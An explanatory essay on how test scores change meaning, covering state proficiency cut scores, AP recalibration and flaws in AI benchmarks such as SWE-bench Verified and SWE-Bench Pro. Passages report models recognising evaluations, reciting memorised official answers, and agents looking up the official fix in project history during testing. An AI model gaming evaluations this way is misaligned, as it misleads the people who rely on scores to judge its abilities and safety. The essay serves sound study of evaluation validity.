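Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that a more basic difference between AI and schools is that AI can adapt to a test without a person planning it. A teacher has to understand a test, think of a way to prepare for it and carry out the plan. According to Gasser and colleagues, benchmarks feed directly into the reward a model learns to maximise, and the model adapts even during the evaluation. Volkswagen engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test and change how the car ran, but Gasser and colleagues say an AI model could learn to do this without any engineer.

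They are right about agents that discover shortcuts in training. Nobody has to think of the shortcut first, and a training run can try far more possibilities than a teacher could. But most benchmarks don't work this way. A model normally doesn't change during a benchmark or receive its score, so someone has to use the score to choose new training data, adjust the harness or pick a variant. People at Meta submitted the 27 variants, and people at Google chose Gemma's training data. Wang and Heckel's models did learn during the test, but only because the researchers had set them up to do so.

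The essay gives the example of the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI disclosed that several benchmarks had accidentally got into the model's training data. Such an accident can raise a score, but it isn't adaptation to a score. The essay also cites evidence that models can recognise when they are being evaluated. This is a serious problem for a safety test, which a model can pass by behaving well only while it is being watched, but recognising a mathematics test doesn't help a model solve the problems.

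Developers can automate many of the human steps, and a company that rewards a model for success on thousands of benchmark-like tasks comes close to what Gasser and colleagues describe. But the company still chose those tasks and could disclose them. The essay also overstates its case in saying that benchmarks inevitably break down under pressure, since progress on ImageNet carried over in full to new photographs.

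## Changes in what a score means, and tests that reach their ceiling

Scores from different years are comparable only if the score means the same thing each time, and preparation for the test can change what it means. When GSM8K was new, a score of 60 per cent was evidence that a model could solve grade-school word problems, but it became weaker evidence once some models had memorised part of the benchmark. This kind of change, in which a score keeps its name but comes to measure something different, is called construct drift.

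The meaning of a score can change because of a change in the test, the test-takers or the label that officials attach to a result. For example, when a state moves a test from paper to screen, the result begins to depend partly on typing. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, keeps its name while its makers add new problems. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 158 benchmarks, grouped LiveCodeBench's editions into major versions and had to assume that their difficulty had stayed the same.

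Test-takers can also find a new way to succeed on an unchanged test. For example, as more seventh-graders learn the trick for comparing numbers in scientific notation, the same average score indicates less understanding of exponents.

Labels such as "proficient" usually depend on a cut score, the lowest score that earns the label. If a state lowers its cut score, a pupil who answers the same questions correctly can move from "basic" to "proficient".

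The right way to check for a change in what a score means depends on the cause. An official who suspects that the score required for a label has changed can apply the old cut score to the new results. If the test itself has changed, researchers can give both versions to the same people. If test-takers may have found a shortcut, researchers need an audit test with a different design. Drift also includes more than score inflation, because a score's meaning can change while scores fall, as happened in Oklahoma in 2025 when the state raised its cut scores.

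### Too little of the construct, or something else besides

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, described two threats to the meaning of a score. Construct under-representation occurs when a test covers too little of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something else affects the score. This can make a test too hard for some people, as when long word problems prevent a pupil who is new to English from showing their mathematical skill. It can also make a test too easy, as when pupils learn to eliminate wrong answers.

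In Koretz's formula for inflation, a topic is under-represented if its test weight is too small, and an influence is irrelevant if it has a test weight but no inference weight.

Neither flaw causes drift if its effect stays constant, because a constant effect cancels out of the trend, as constant low effort on an audit test does. But suppose long word problems lower a school's mathematics average by 4 points, and the loss grows to 8 points as more pupils arrive who are new to English. The average then falls by 4 points even though no pupil has got worse at mathematics.

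Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt Messick's advice to narrow a conclusion when the evidence supports only some of its assumptions. After a state changes its cut score, for instance, people can still use the pass rate to compare two schools in the same year, but not to compare this year's pupils with last year's.

### Moving the line for "proficient"

Some American states report that 65 or 70 per cent of their pupils are proficient, and others only about 30 per cent, partly because each state sets its own threshold (McGrath, 2026, *Comparing States’ Standards for Proficiency in Math and Reading*). States also move their thresholds. Illinois lowered its thresholds in August 2025. In third-grade mathematics, for example, the score a pupil needed fell from 750 to 732 (Wells, 2025, *Illinois Lowers Proficiency Benchmarks on State Tests*). Officials expected the share of proficient pupils to rise from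 41 to 53 per cent in English and from 28 to 38 per cent in mathematics. The first results under the new rules were 52 per cent in English and 38 per cent in mathematics (Chalkbeat, 2025).

If scores follow a bell curve, lowering the passing score by about 0.28 standard deviations raises the mathematics pass rate from 28 to 38 per cent. Anyone who mistook this increase for learning would conclude that Illinois students had gained more than Tennessee students did from small classes.

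The Illinois State Board of Education (2025) argued that the old cut scores did not match other evidence of readiness for college and work, and that they directed extra support to the wrong pupils and schools. This is a reasonable argument for new cut scores, since people choose them and can set them too high. But it does not justify comparing pass rates from before and after the change. According to Chalkbeat, the board did not release figures that would have let the public make a fair comparison.

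Illinois had earlier moved in the opposite direction. The Illinois Association of School Boards points out that mathematics proficiency fell from about 85 per cent in 2012 to under 30 per cent in 2015, while the state's pupils showed no measurable change against national percentiles. The state had raised its standards for proficiency and introduced a new test.

*Stricter scoring causes major drop in Oklahoma math, reading test results* (KGOU, 2025) reports that Oklahoma lowered its cut scores in 2024 and published the results without mentioning the change. That year, 51 per cent of third-graders counted as proficient in reading. After journalists discovered the change, the state restored the old standard, and in 2025 the figure was 27 per cent. The official in charge of school accountability said that pupils were learning as much as before, and that the stricter standard was closer to national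 testing and better at showing who was on track for college. Her agency advised people to treat 2024 as an outlier and compare 2025 with 2023.

NAEP can reveal such changes because states do not control its standards. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* reports that New York announced gains across the board in 2024 after lowering its threshold, while its proficiency rates fell on half of its NAEP tests. Most of Wisconsin's NAEP scores also fell in the year it reported higher proficiency under a lower standard. Wisconsin had also renamed its levels, and an official quoted in Route Fifty's *Responding to post-pandemic norms, more states are lowering test standards* (2024) said comparing the two years was "like apples to apple juice". Defenders say that states routinely revise their standards and that new ones can describe pupils' knowledge more accurately.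 Critics objected mainly to the timing, because parents needed to know how much learning their children had lost in the pandemic.

In November 2026 Pennsylvania's state board voted 9 to 5 against new cut scores. Redelmeier (2026), in *Pennsylvania board rejected changes to state cut scores*, reports that education officials had proposed them only two weeks earlier, saying they would be more accurate and place more pupils in the "advanced" category. Several board members thought the process too rushed for the public to comment. One, a state senator, also objected to making 2026 the baseline for later years, because nearly half the pupils had taken the test online for the first time and technical problems had occurred. If those problems lowered scores in 2026, any later recovery would look like learning. Because of the vote, officials had to rescore the tests of about 900,000 pupils under the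 old rules.

### Recalibrating Advanced Placement

A similar dispute concerns Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which the College Board sets for college-level courses in high schools. Examiners convert a student's total points to a score from 1 to 5, and many colleges give credit for a 3 or higher. Until 2022, panels of 10 to 18 educators reviewed the conversion for each subject every five to ten years. The College Board then began to replace the panels with what it calls evidence-based standard setting, which combines the views of hundreds of college teachers with detailed data on students' answers. The College Board's *AP Score Changes* (2024) lists nine subjects in which this raised scores between 2022 and 2024. In US Government, the share of students with a 4 or 5 rose from 24.1 to 49 per cent in a single year, according to Education Next's *Grade Inflation Sends AP Test Scores Soaring*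 (2024).

Nine subjects went through the process in 2025. The table gives the percentage of exams that earned a 3 or higher, as reported in the College Board's *2025 AP Exams* (2025).

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 1 | 47 | 66 | +19 |
| English Language | 55 | 74 | +19 |
| Environmental Science | 54 | 69 | +15 |
| Psychology | 62 | 72 | +10 |
| Human Geography | 56 | 65 | +9 |
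| English Literature | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| Physics 2 | 71 | 72 | +1 |
| Physics C: Electricity and Magnetism | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Physics C: Mechanics | 76 | 72 | −4 |

Pass rates rose by 9 to 19 points in the five subjects where they had been lowest, and fell or hardly changed in the other four. All nine rates ended up between 65 and 74 per cent.

Paul Peterson, a professor of government at Harvard, calls this score inflation in Education Next's *Admissions Officers Beware*. On nine of the most popular AP exams, the average pass rate rose from about 52 per cent in 2021 to 71 per cent in 2025, while American pupils' results on NAEP and the international PISA tests were flat or falling. Those tests sample all pupils, so AP students could still have improved. The timing is better evidence, because the largest rise on each exam came in the year the new method took effect, and teachers in different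 subjects are unlikely to have improved exactly on that schedule. But Peterson's claim that scores rise substantially wherever the College Board applies the method is too strong, as the physics results show.

Trevor Packer, who runs the AP programme, denies in Education Next's *AP Exams Are as Rigorous as Ever* that the exams have become easier. He says the questions are as hard as before and the conversion of points into scores has become more precise. He and Peterson therefore agree that the conversion changed but disagree about whether the old or the new one was right.

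The old panels were erratic. The College Board points out that in 2014 a panel raised the pass rate in Spanish Language from 56 to 89 per cent, and a year later another cut the rate in physics from 60 to 37. It also argues that AP is still stricter than college grading. For the 2025 English Language exam, 773 professors compared the questions with their own final exams. They gave 37 per cent of their students an A but judged that only 11 per cent would earn one on the AP exam.

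Some of the College Board's other evidence is less relevant. Students who earned a 3 in US History in 2017 and 2018 did well in later college history courses, but they had met the old standard, unlike the students at issue, who would once have received a 2 and now receive a 3. In 2022, students with a 2 averaged 1084 on a preliminary version of the SAT, compared with 1058 for college students with an A in the equivalent history course. This suggests that the students with a 2 could cope with college, but it does not show how much American history they know.

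The exams may have changed as well. *The Decline and Fall of Rigor in Advanced Placement* (Moscatiello, 2026) argues that over two decades they have come to require less knowledge and easier writing, and to use shorter and simpler texts. It also argues that students get more time and more generous marking. Moscatiello, who founded a company that prepares students for AP exams, attributes the decline to neglect by separate committees rather than a plan. Packer's statement that the exams have not changed is too broad in at least one respect, since the College Board itself says it changed the marking rules for history essays in 2024 to distinguish between weaker students. A reader with only the final scores can't tell how much of a rise came from easier tasks and how much from the new conversion.

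Colleges that give credit for AP scores have begun to respond. In February 2026, the University of California Academic Senate sent the university's campuses concerns and recommendations from three faculty committees in *New College Board Scoring System for Advanced Placement (AP) Exams* (2026). An admissions officer who sees a 4 in US History now needs to know whether the student took the exam before or after 2024.

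### Benchmarks without an agreed construct

School systems publish a curriculum, so people can argue about whether a test still reflects it, but many AI benchmarks have nothing comparable. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, used a language model to screen the likely candidates, and had 29 experts select and read the papers that remained.

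About 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 48 per cent of those definitions to be contested. That leaves about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks (0.78 × 0.52) with a definition that most specialists would accept. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

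These figures depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the share of contested definitions is approximate. The review also weights all benchmarks equally, whether every developer reports them or nobody uses them. Definitions have also become harder to write. Bean, Hafner and colleagues note in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an article on the review, that benchmarks have moved from clear tasks such as reading handwritten digits to vague ones such as "reasoning" and "harmlessness". Without an agreed definition of reasoning, researchers cannot show that a reasoning benchmark has stopped measuring it.

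The review's examples include both of Messick's threats, though Bean and colleagues do not sort them that way. Some benchmarks show under-representation because they borrow questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. These questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so they reveal little about how models handle large numbers, which language models often get wrong. An irrelevant influence enters when a benchmark requires answers in a strict computer format, as 21 per cent of the reviewed benchmarks did at least in part, because a model can solve a problem and still lose the point by misplacing a bracket.

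Missing statistics matter most when scores are close. Suppose two models score 72 and 74 per cent on 500 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so if their errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. The 2-point gap is smaller than its standard error, but readers who see only the two scores would not know that.

### When the best models score alike

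Such narrow leads become common as a benchmark ages and the scores of its leading models converge. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell the best models apart and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but far from that ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, a mathematics benchmark has stagnated if the five best models all score about 15 per cent, and a new training method might spread their scores out again. If all five score 97 per cent, the benchmark is saturated, and the scores have hardly any room to spread out.

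Their index measures how close together the leaders are. Let s₁ and s₅ be the scores of the best and fifth-best models, written as fractions, and let m be the number of items the formula counts. Then

SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m], R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and S = exp(−R²).

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two models, and R is the gap divided by that error. S is 1 if the models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when S is at least 0.9.

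Suppose the best model scores 92 per cent on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 90. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items, here 20, because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and they did not want size to dominate the results. With m = 20, the standard error of the gap between the two scores (SE) is 0.090, the gap divided by that error (R) is 0.22, and the saturation index (S) is about 0.95, which is very high. With m = 400, SE is 0.020, R is 0.99 and S is about 0.38, which is moderate.

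The formula also treats the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same items. Suppose the best model solved ten items that the fifth-ranked model missed, and the fifth-ranked model solved two that the best missed. The scores are still 92 and 90 per cent, but the standard error with all 400 items is below 0.009. R is then about 2.3 and S is about 0.005, which is in the lowest category. Researchers need each model's answer to every item for this calculation, but leaderboards often publish only totals.

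In another way, the categories are strict about what counts as saturated. By the usual 95 per cent rule, two scores are distinguishable only if R is above 1.96, which means S is below about 0.02. A benchmark with an S of 0.1 therefore counts as having low saturation, even though the gap between its first and fifth models could easily be due to chance.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 rated very high. The index treats the best observed score as the ceiling and doesn't measure whether the leading models are close to full marks, so some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated.

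The count also depends heavily on the square root. When the researchers counted every item, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category, and when they ignored size, only 14 did. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. The index is therefore better for deciding which of two benchmarks is more saturated than for supporting the claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

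According to their abstract, saturation becomes more common with age, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, and the simple trend was not statistically significant. In an analysis of several properties together, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors. The result for the number of items follows partly from how S is defined, since a larger m makes S smaller whenever there is a gap.

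Zhu and colleagues measure the spread of scores separately from the distance to the ceiling. On their scale from 0 to 1, Humanity's Last Exam has 0.63 of its headroom left, AIME 2025 has 0.12 and GSM8K has 0.09. Yet AIME 2025 separates models slightly better than Humanity's Last Exam does. This is possible because they compare models of all strengths, and a test can still rank most of them well when the best are close to the maximum score. The figures cover models released up to April 2026, so later models will have reduced that headroom.

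### Mistakes in the answer key

Headroom is also smaller than it looks if the answer key contains mistakes, and those mistakes account for a larger share of the lost points as scores approach the top of the scale. If 6 per cent of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 94 per cent, because it gets no credit for its true answers to those items. A model that gives the true answer to half of the items scores 0.94 × 50, or 47 per cent, and the faulty key accounts for 3 of the 53 points it loses. A model that gives the true answer to 98 per cent of them scores 92.1 per cent, and the key accounts for about 5.9 of the 7.9 points it loses.

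Faulty items can also reverse a ranking. If 6 per cent of the items have wrong official answers, a model that gives the true answer to 99 per cent of items scores 0.94 × 99, or 93.1. A model that gets 97 per cent of the sound items right, and has memorised the official wrong answers to half of the faulty ones, scores 0.94 × 97 + 3, or 94.2. Near the ceiling, a higher score may therefore be a sign of contamination.

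MMLU was close to its ceiling before developers moved on from it. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues had people recheck 5,700 of its questions and estimated that 6.49 per cent of the benchmark contained errors. Among the virology questions they examined, the figure was 57 per cent. Some faulty questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, while others had several correct answers, no correct answer, or unclear wording. A perfect model would probably have scored a little above 93.5 per cent, because it could still have gained points on some of these questions. The leading models of 2024 scored around 90 per cent, so much of the gap between them and full marks was due to faulty questions.

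Humanity's Last Exam is much harder and includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed. This filter tends to raise the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80 per cent of the 950 sound ones. Only 190 sound questions remain, but nearly all the faulty ones do, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions then make up about 50 of 240, or 21 per cent, up from 5 per cent of the submissions. Human reviewers can remove some of them, but checking is most difficult for the hardest questions.

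FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. It concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and may not behave like a noble gas. The exam's makers had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and put the rate of disagreement at about 18 per cent. Experts can disagree about a sound question, so neither figure is an exact error rate. But if even the lower figure is roughly right, a model that answered every question in these subjects correctly could still score only a little above 80 per cent.

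Coding benchmarks can have the same fault when their automatic checks reject a program that works.

### When a ceiling is good news

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be a success. If a benchmark measures a clearly defined ability well, and the best models all score near its true ceiling, they have probably mastered the task. On MNIST, for example, models make so few errors that researchers can reasonably say computers can read clearly written digits of that kind, and they gain nothing by competing to eliminate the remaining errors. Similarly, a driving examiner would be pleased if every candidate knew the road signs, even though the test would be useless for finding the best driver.

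A saturated benchmark can also remain useful as a minimum requirement, and Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such benchmarks as basic checks. Even though all the leading models pass GSM8K, a developer who changes a model's training can run it to make sure the new version has not become worse at arithmetic.

It matters more to someone who needs a task done many times without a mistake. Suppose one model succeeds at each step of a job 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, the first completes a 20-step job about 82 per cent of the time and the second about 98 per cent. But on a 400-item benchmark of single steps, the first would make about four errors and the second usually none or one. Two mistakes in the answer key would hide much of that difference.

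## SWE-bench Verified: adopted as a standard, audited and withdrawn

Coding benchmarks grade answers with automatic tests rather than an ordinary answer key, because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. Like answer keys, these tests can be wrong. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 as a more reliable version of an existing benchmark and abandoned in February 2026. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation five months later.

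### From a bug report to a benchmark task

Academic researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, using the public records of 12 open-source Python software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how they built each task. They started with a bug report and the repair a programmer had submitted for it, along with tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. They took the code as it stood just before the repair and kept the tests. An AI agent receives the bug report and the old code, but not the tests, and has to write its own repair.

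Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others passed both before and after the human repair, so they show whether the agent has broken something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

This method supplies realistic tasks with little effort, but the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular repair, not to grade other people's. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that it ignored a certain setting, and asked whether they had missed something. The project's programmers decided to phase out the setting, and their test required a warning in the exact words they had chosen. An agent that saw only the user's report could hardly have guessed that wording.

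### How OpenAI chose 500 tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, a system for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. The ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. Impossible tasks in the benchmark would have made a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was.

Working with the SWE-bench team, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks for vague bug reports and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject a correct repair. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent and chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. It kept as many long tasks as it could, but only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than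 an hour.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16 per cent of the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Easier tasks could explain part of the increase, but success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected when impossible tasks are removed. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen material from the projects used in the benchmark.

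Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the score soon appeared regularly in launch announcements, sales presentations and executive briefings. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers who had come to routinely use outside benchmark scores when choosing a model.

By early 2026 the leading models had similar scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and one new version of Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 0.1 points lower than the version before it, a difference of half a task out of 500. The host of Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI employees, joked that the companies were taking turns to add a tenth of a point.

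### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company selected the 138 tasks, 27.6 per cent of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4 per cent.

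In 49 of these tasks the tests were too narrow, meaning they required some detail of the human repair that wasn't in the bug report. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The report was a request for better diagrams, and the programmer who made the change happened to write a new function named get_annotation. The tests load that function by name, so an agent that did the same job with a differently named function would fail before the tests checked any diagrams.

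Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, meaning they also checked for things the task hadn't asked for. In one, from the mathematics library SymPy, a function for finding roots missed one of the solutions. The human programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. OpenAI saw models fix the described bug and then fail because of the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

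If an honest model could pass none of the 82, its highest possible score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6 per cent.

The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the leading model could solve about 13 more tasks before reaching the ceiling. This ceiling is approximate, because an agent may guess the name get_annotation by luck, and o3 had solved some of the 138 tasks some of the time. According to Latent Space, the SWE-bench team put the ceiling between 87 and 95 per cent, which would mean 25 to 65 impossible tasks. The 59.4 per cent figure is easy to misquote, since it applies only to tasks chosen because a model had trouble with them. The 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark.

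Many faults could survive even with three reviewers and such a strict rule. Suppose 1,200 of the original 1,699 tasks were faulty and each reviewer independently missed 40 per cent of the faults. All three would miss 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, leaving about 77 faulty tasks in the benchmark. Olivia Watkins, one of the OpenAI researchers interviewed, said faults are much easier to find when a reviewer can look at a capable agent's best attempt, and agents in 2024 could not produce attempts as good as those of 2026.

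### Reciting the answers

GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the task never explicitly asked for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web software used in the task, had introduced such a setting around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 appears to have gained points in much the same way as the hypothetical model in the previous section, by memorising the official answers to faulty questions.

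OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach between them. Because it also had access to the official repair, OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced parts of the official material for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced an exact repair from a fragment of a bug report. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave details of both the description and the repair from only a task's identification number.

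These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, or how much this raised its score. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work therefore goes beyond its evidence. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president who had worked on the benchmark, was more careful in the interview, saying that the benchmark still measured a useful ability but that OpenAI no longer trusted further gains now that scores had reached about 80 per cent.

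Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the argument that the benchmark is invalid because its data are public, pointing out that scores were close to zero at first (Press, 2026). This is a good reply to the claim that public repairs alone are enough to produce a high score, since early models could have trained on many of them and still failed. But it does not rebut OpenAI's evidence about much larger models trained after the benchmark became famous.

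### A score above the ceiling

Two months after OpenAI's audit, Anthropic reported in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. That is about 470 tasks, so even if the model solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI had not faulted, it must have passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have remembered them, or been unusually good at guessing what a project's programmers would do. Some of the 82 may also have been more solvable than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

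Anthropic tested the first explanation. An AI auditor compared each attempt with the official repair and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it, ignoring similarities that a competent programmer would produce independently. A second check looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any compared model's attempt looked suspicious and recalculated the scores. At its reference threshold, this removed 8 to 15 per cent of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On Verified, the lead had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained.

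Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, although it acknowledged that the results were consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks. It was checking its own product with imperfect detectors, but the result held at every threshold it tried. Even a flawed benchmark could therefore show that one model was much better than another, but it could not reliably rank models whose scores differed by a tenth of a point, as companies had been using it to do.

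### Five months with SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built from larger and more varied code changes. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. Latent Space noted that OpenAI was well behind the leaders on Pro, so the recommendation was not obviously self-serving. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also moved its own dashboard from Verified to Pro and tested every model with the same agent software. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks in four programming languages.

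Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI had reviewed in two ways. AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Scale AI seems not to have published a reply.

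| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 500 | 731 |
| OpenAI's recommendation | August 2024 to February 2026 | February to July 2026 |
| Faulty tasks found | 82, among 138 examined | 200 or 249, among 286 examined |
| Highest possible score if all of these were impossible | 83.6% | 72.6% or 65.9% |
| Best score before the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% |

### How a model can score 80 per cent when 30 per cent of tasks are broken

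The last two rows of the table are consistent for SWE-Bench Pro if a "broken" task can still be solved. OpenAI found four kinds of fault. Two were the narrow and wide tests from its first audit under new names, and a third was misleading instructions. These three tend to lower scores. The fourth was weak tests, which raise scores because they check so little of the requested change that an incomplete repair can pass.

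The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. If only the other tasks they found broken were impossible, the highest possible score would be 100 − (34.1 − 9.4), or 75.3 per cent. The agents found fewer broken tasks of both kinds, and their figures give a maximum of 76.7 per cent. The best score was still 4 or 5 points higher, or about 30 tasks, so models must have passed some of the supposedly impossible tasks by guessing well or using leaked answers.

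Agents could find the answers during the test itself. According to VentureBeat, a startup called Datacurve checked a sample of attempts at SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. Agents worked on a copy of each project that contained its full history, including the official fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the answer in more than 12 per cent of the reviewed attempts. These lookups accounted for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18 per cent of Opus 4.7's. Google's Gemini models looked up the answer about 1 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

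Datacurve also estimated how often the tests gave the wrong verdict. It chose 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI judge decide whether the repairs worked. The tests rejected correct repairs 24 per cent of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5 per cent of the time. These rates add up to the roughly one-third of verdicts that Datacurve called incorrect, so both seem to be shares of all attempts. If so, the errors made the average score 15.5 points too low (24 − 8.5). However, these estimates rely on an AI judge and only about 90 attempts per model, and Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark.

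### DeepSWE and what followed it

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro a month before OpenAI did. According to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the index began in May 2026 with a set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the company replaced them with Datacurve's DeepSWE in June. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the company made the same switch in its general Intelligence Index.

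DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks, avoids several of the earlier faults. According to the research group Epoch AI, its creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the repairs to the projects concerned, so models have no public answer to learn. They also wrote the marking programs by hand to check what the software does rather than how the agent built it.

SpecPicks' *DeepSWE vs SWE-Bench Pro* (2026) noted that the order of the models changed when Artificial Analysis made the switch. In Datacurve's results, the models' scores spanned about 30 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 70 on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 56 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro to zero. VentureBeat took this drop as a sign that easier and possibly contaminated tests had inflated such models' scores. But DeepSWE's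 official repairs add more than five times as much code on average, so a weak model could fail every task even if it had never seen an answer to the old ones.

DeepSWE stayed in the coding index for four months, until Artificial Analysis replaced it in October 2026 with FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The version in the index since November has 132 unpublished tasks, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. An agent that looks up the official solution scores zero. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8. Rankings can change even between versions of the same benchmark. Of the six models Cognition compared, SWE-2 ranked third on version 1.1 and last on version 2.0.

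The older benchmarks are still in use. Anthropic's April report gave scores on Verified and Pro. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published a SWE-Bench Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5 the same month, with a note about evidence of memorisation. OpenAI also reported 73.1 per cent on an internal coding benchmark that no outsider can check. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still offers results on 484 of its tasks. Stanford AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified* lists it as not saturated, which is reasonable for a comparison of 134 systems ranging from weak to strong.

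### Errors in both directions

Coding scores fell and then recovered after a change of benchmark, much as the 1991 school district's scores did after a change of test. They went from about 80 per cent on Verified to 23.3 per cent on Pro and back to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The district's recovery did not carry over to its old test, but much of the rise in coding scores may be real progress, because SWE-Bench Pro was harder by design and the models tested on it were new and more capable.

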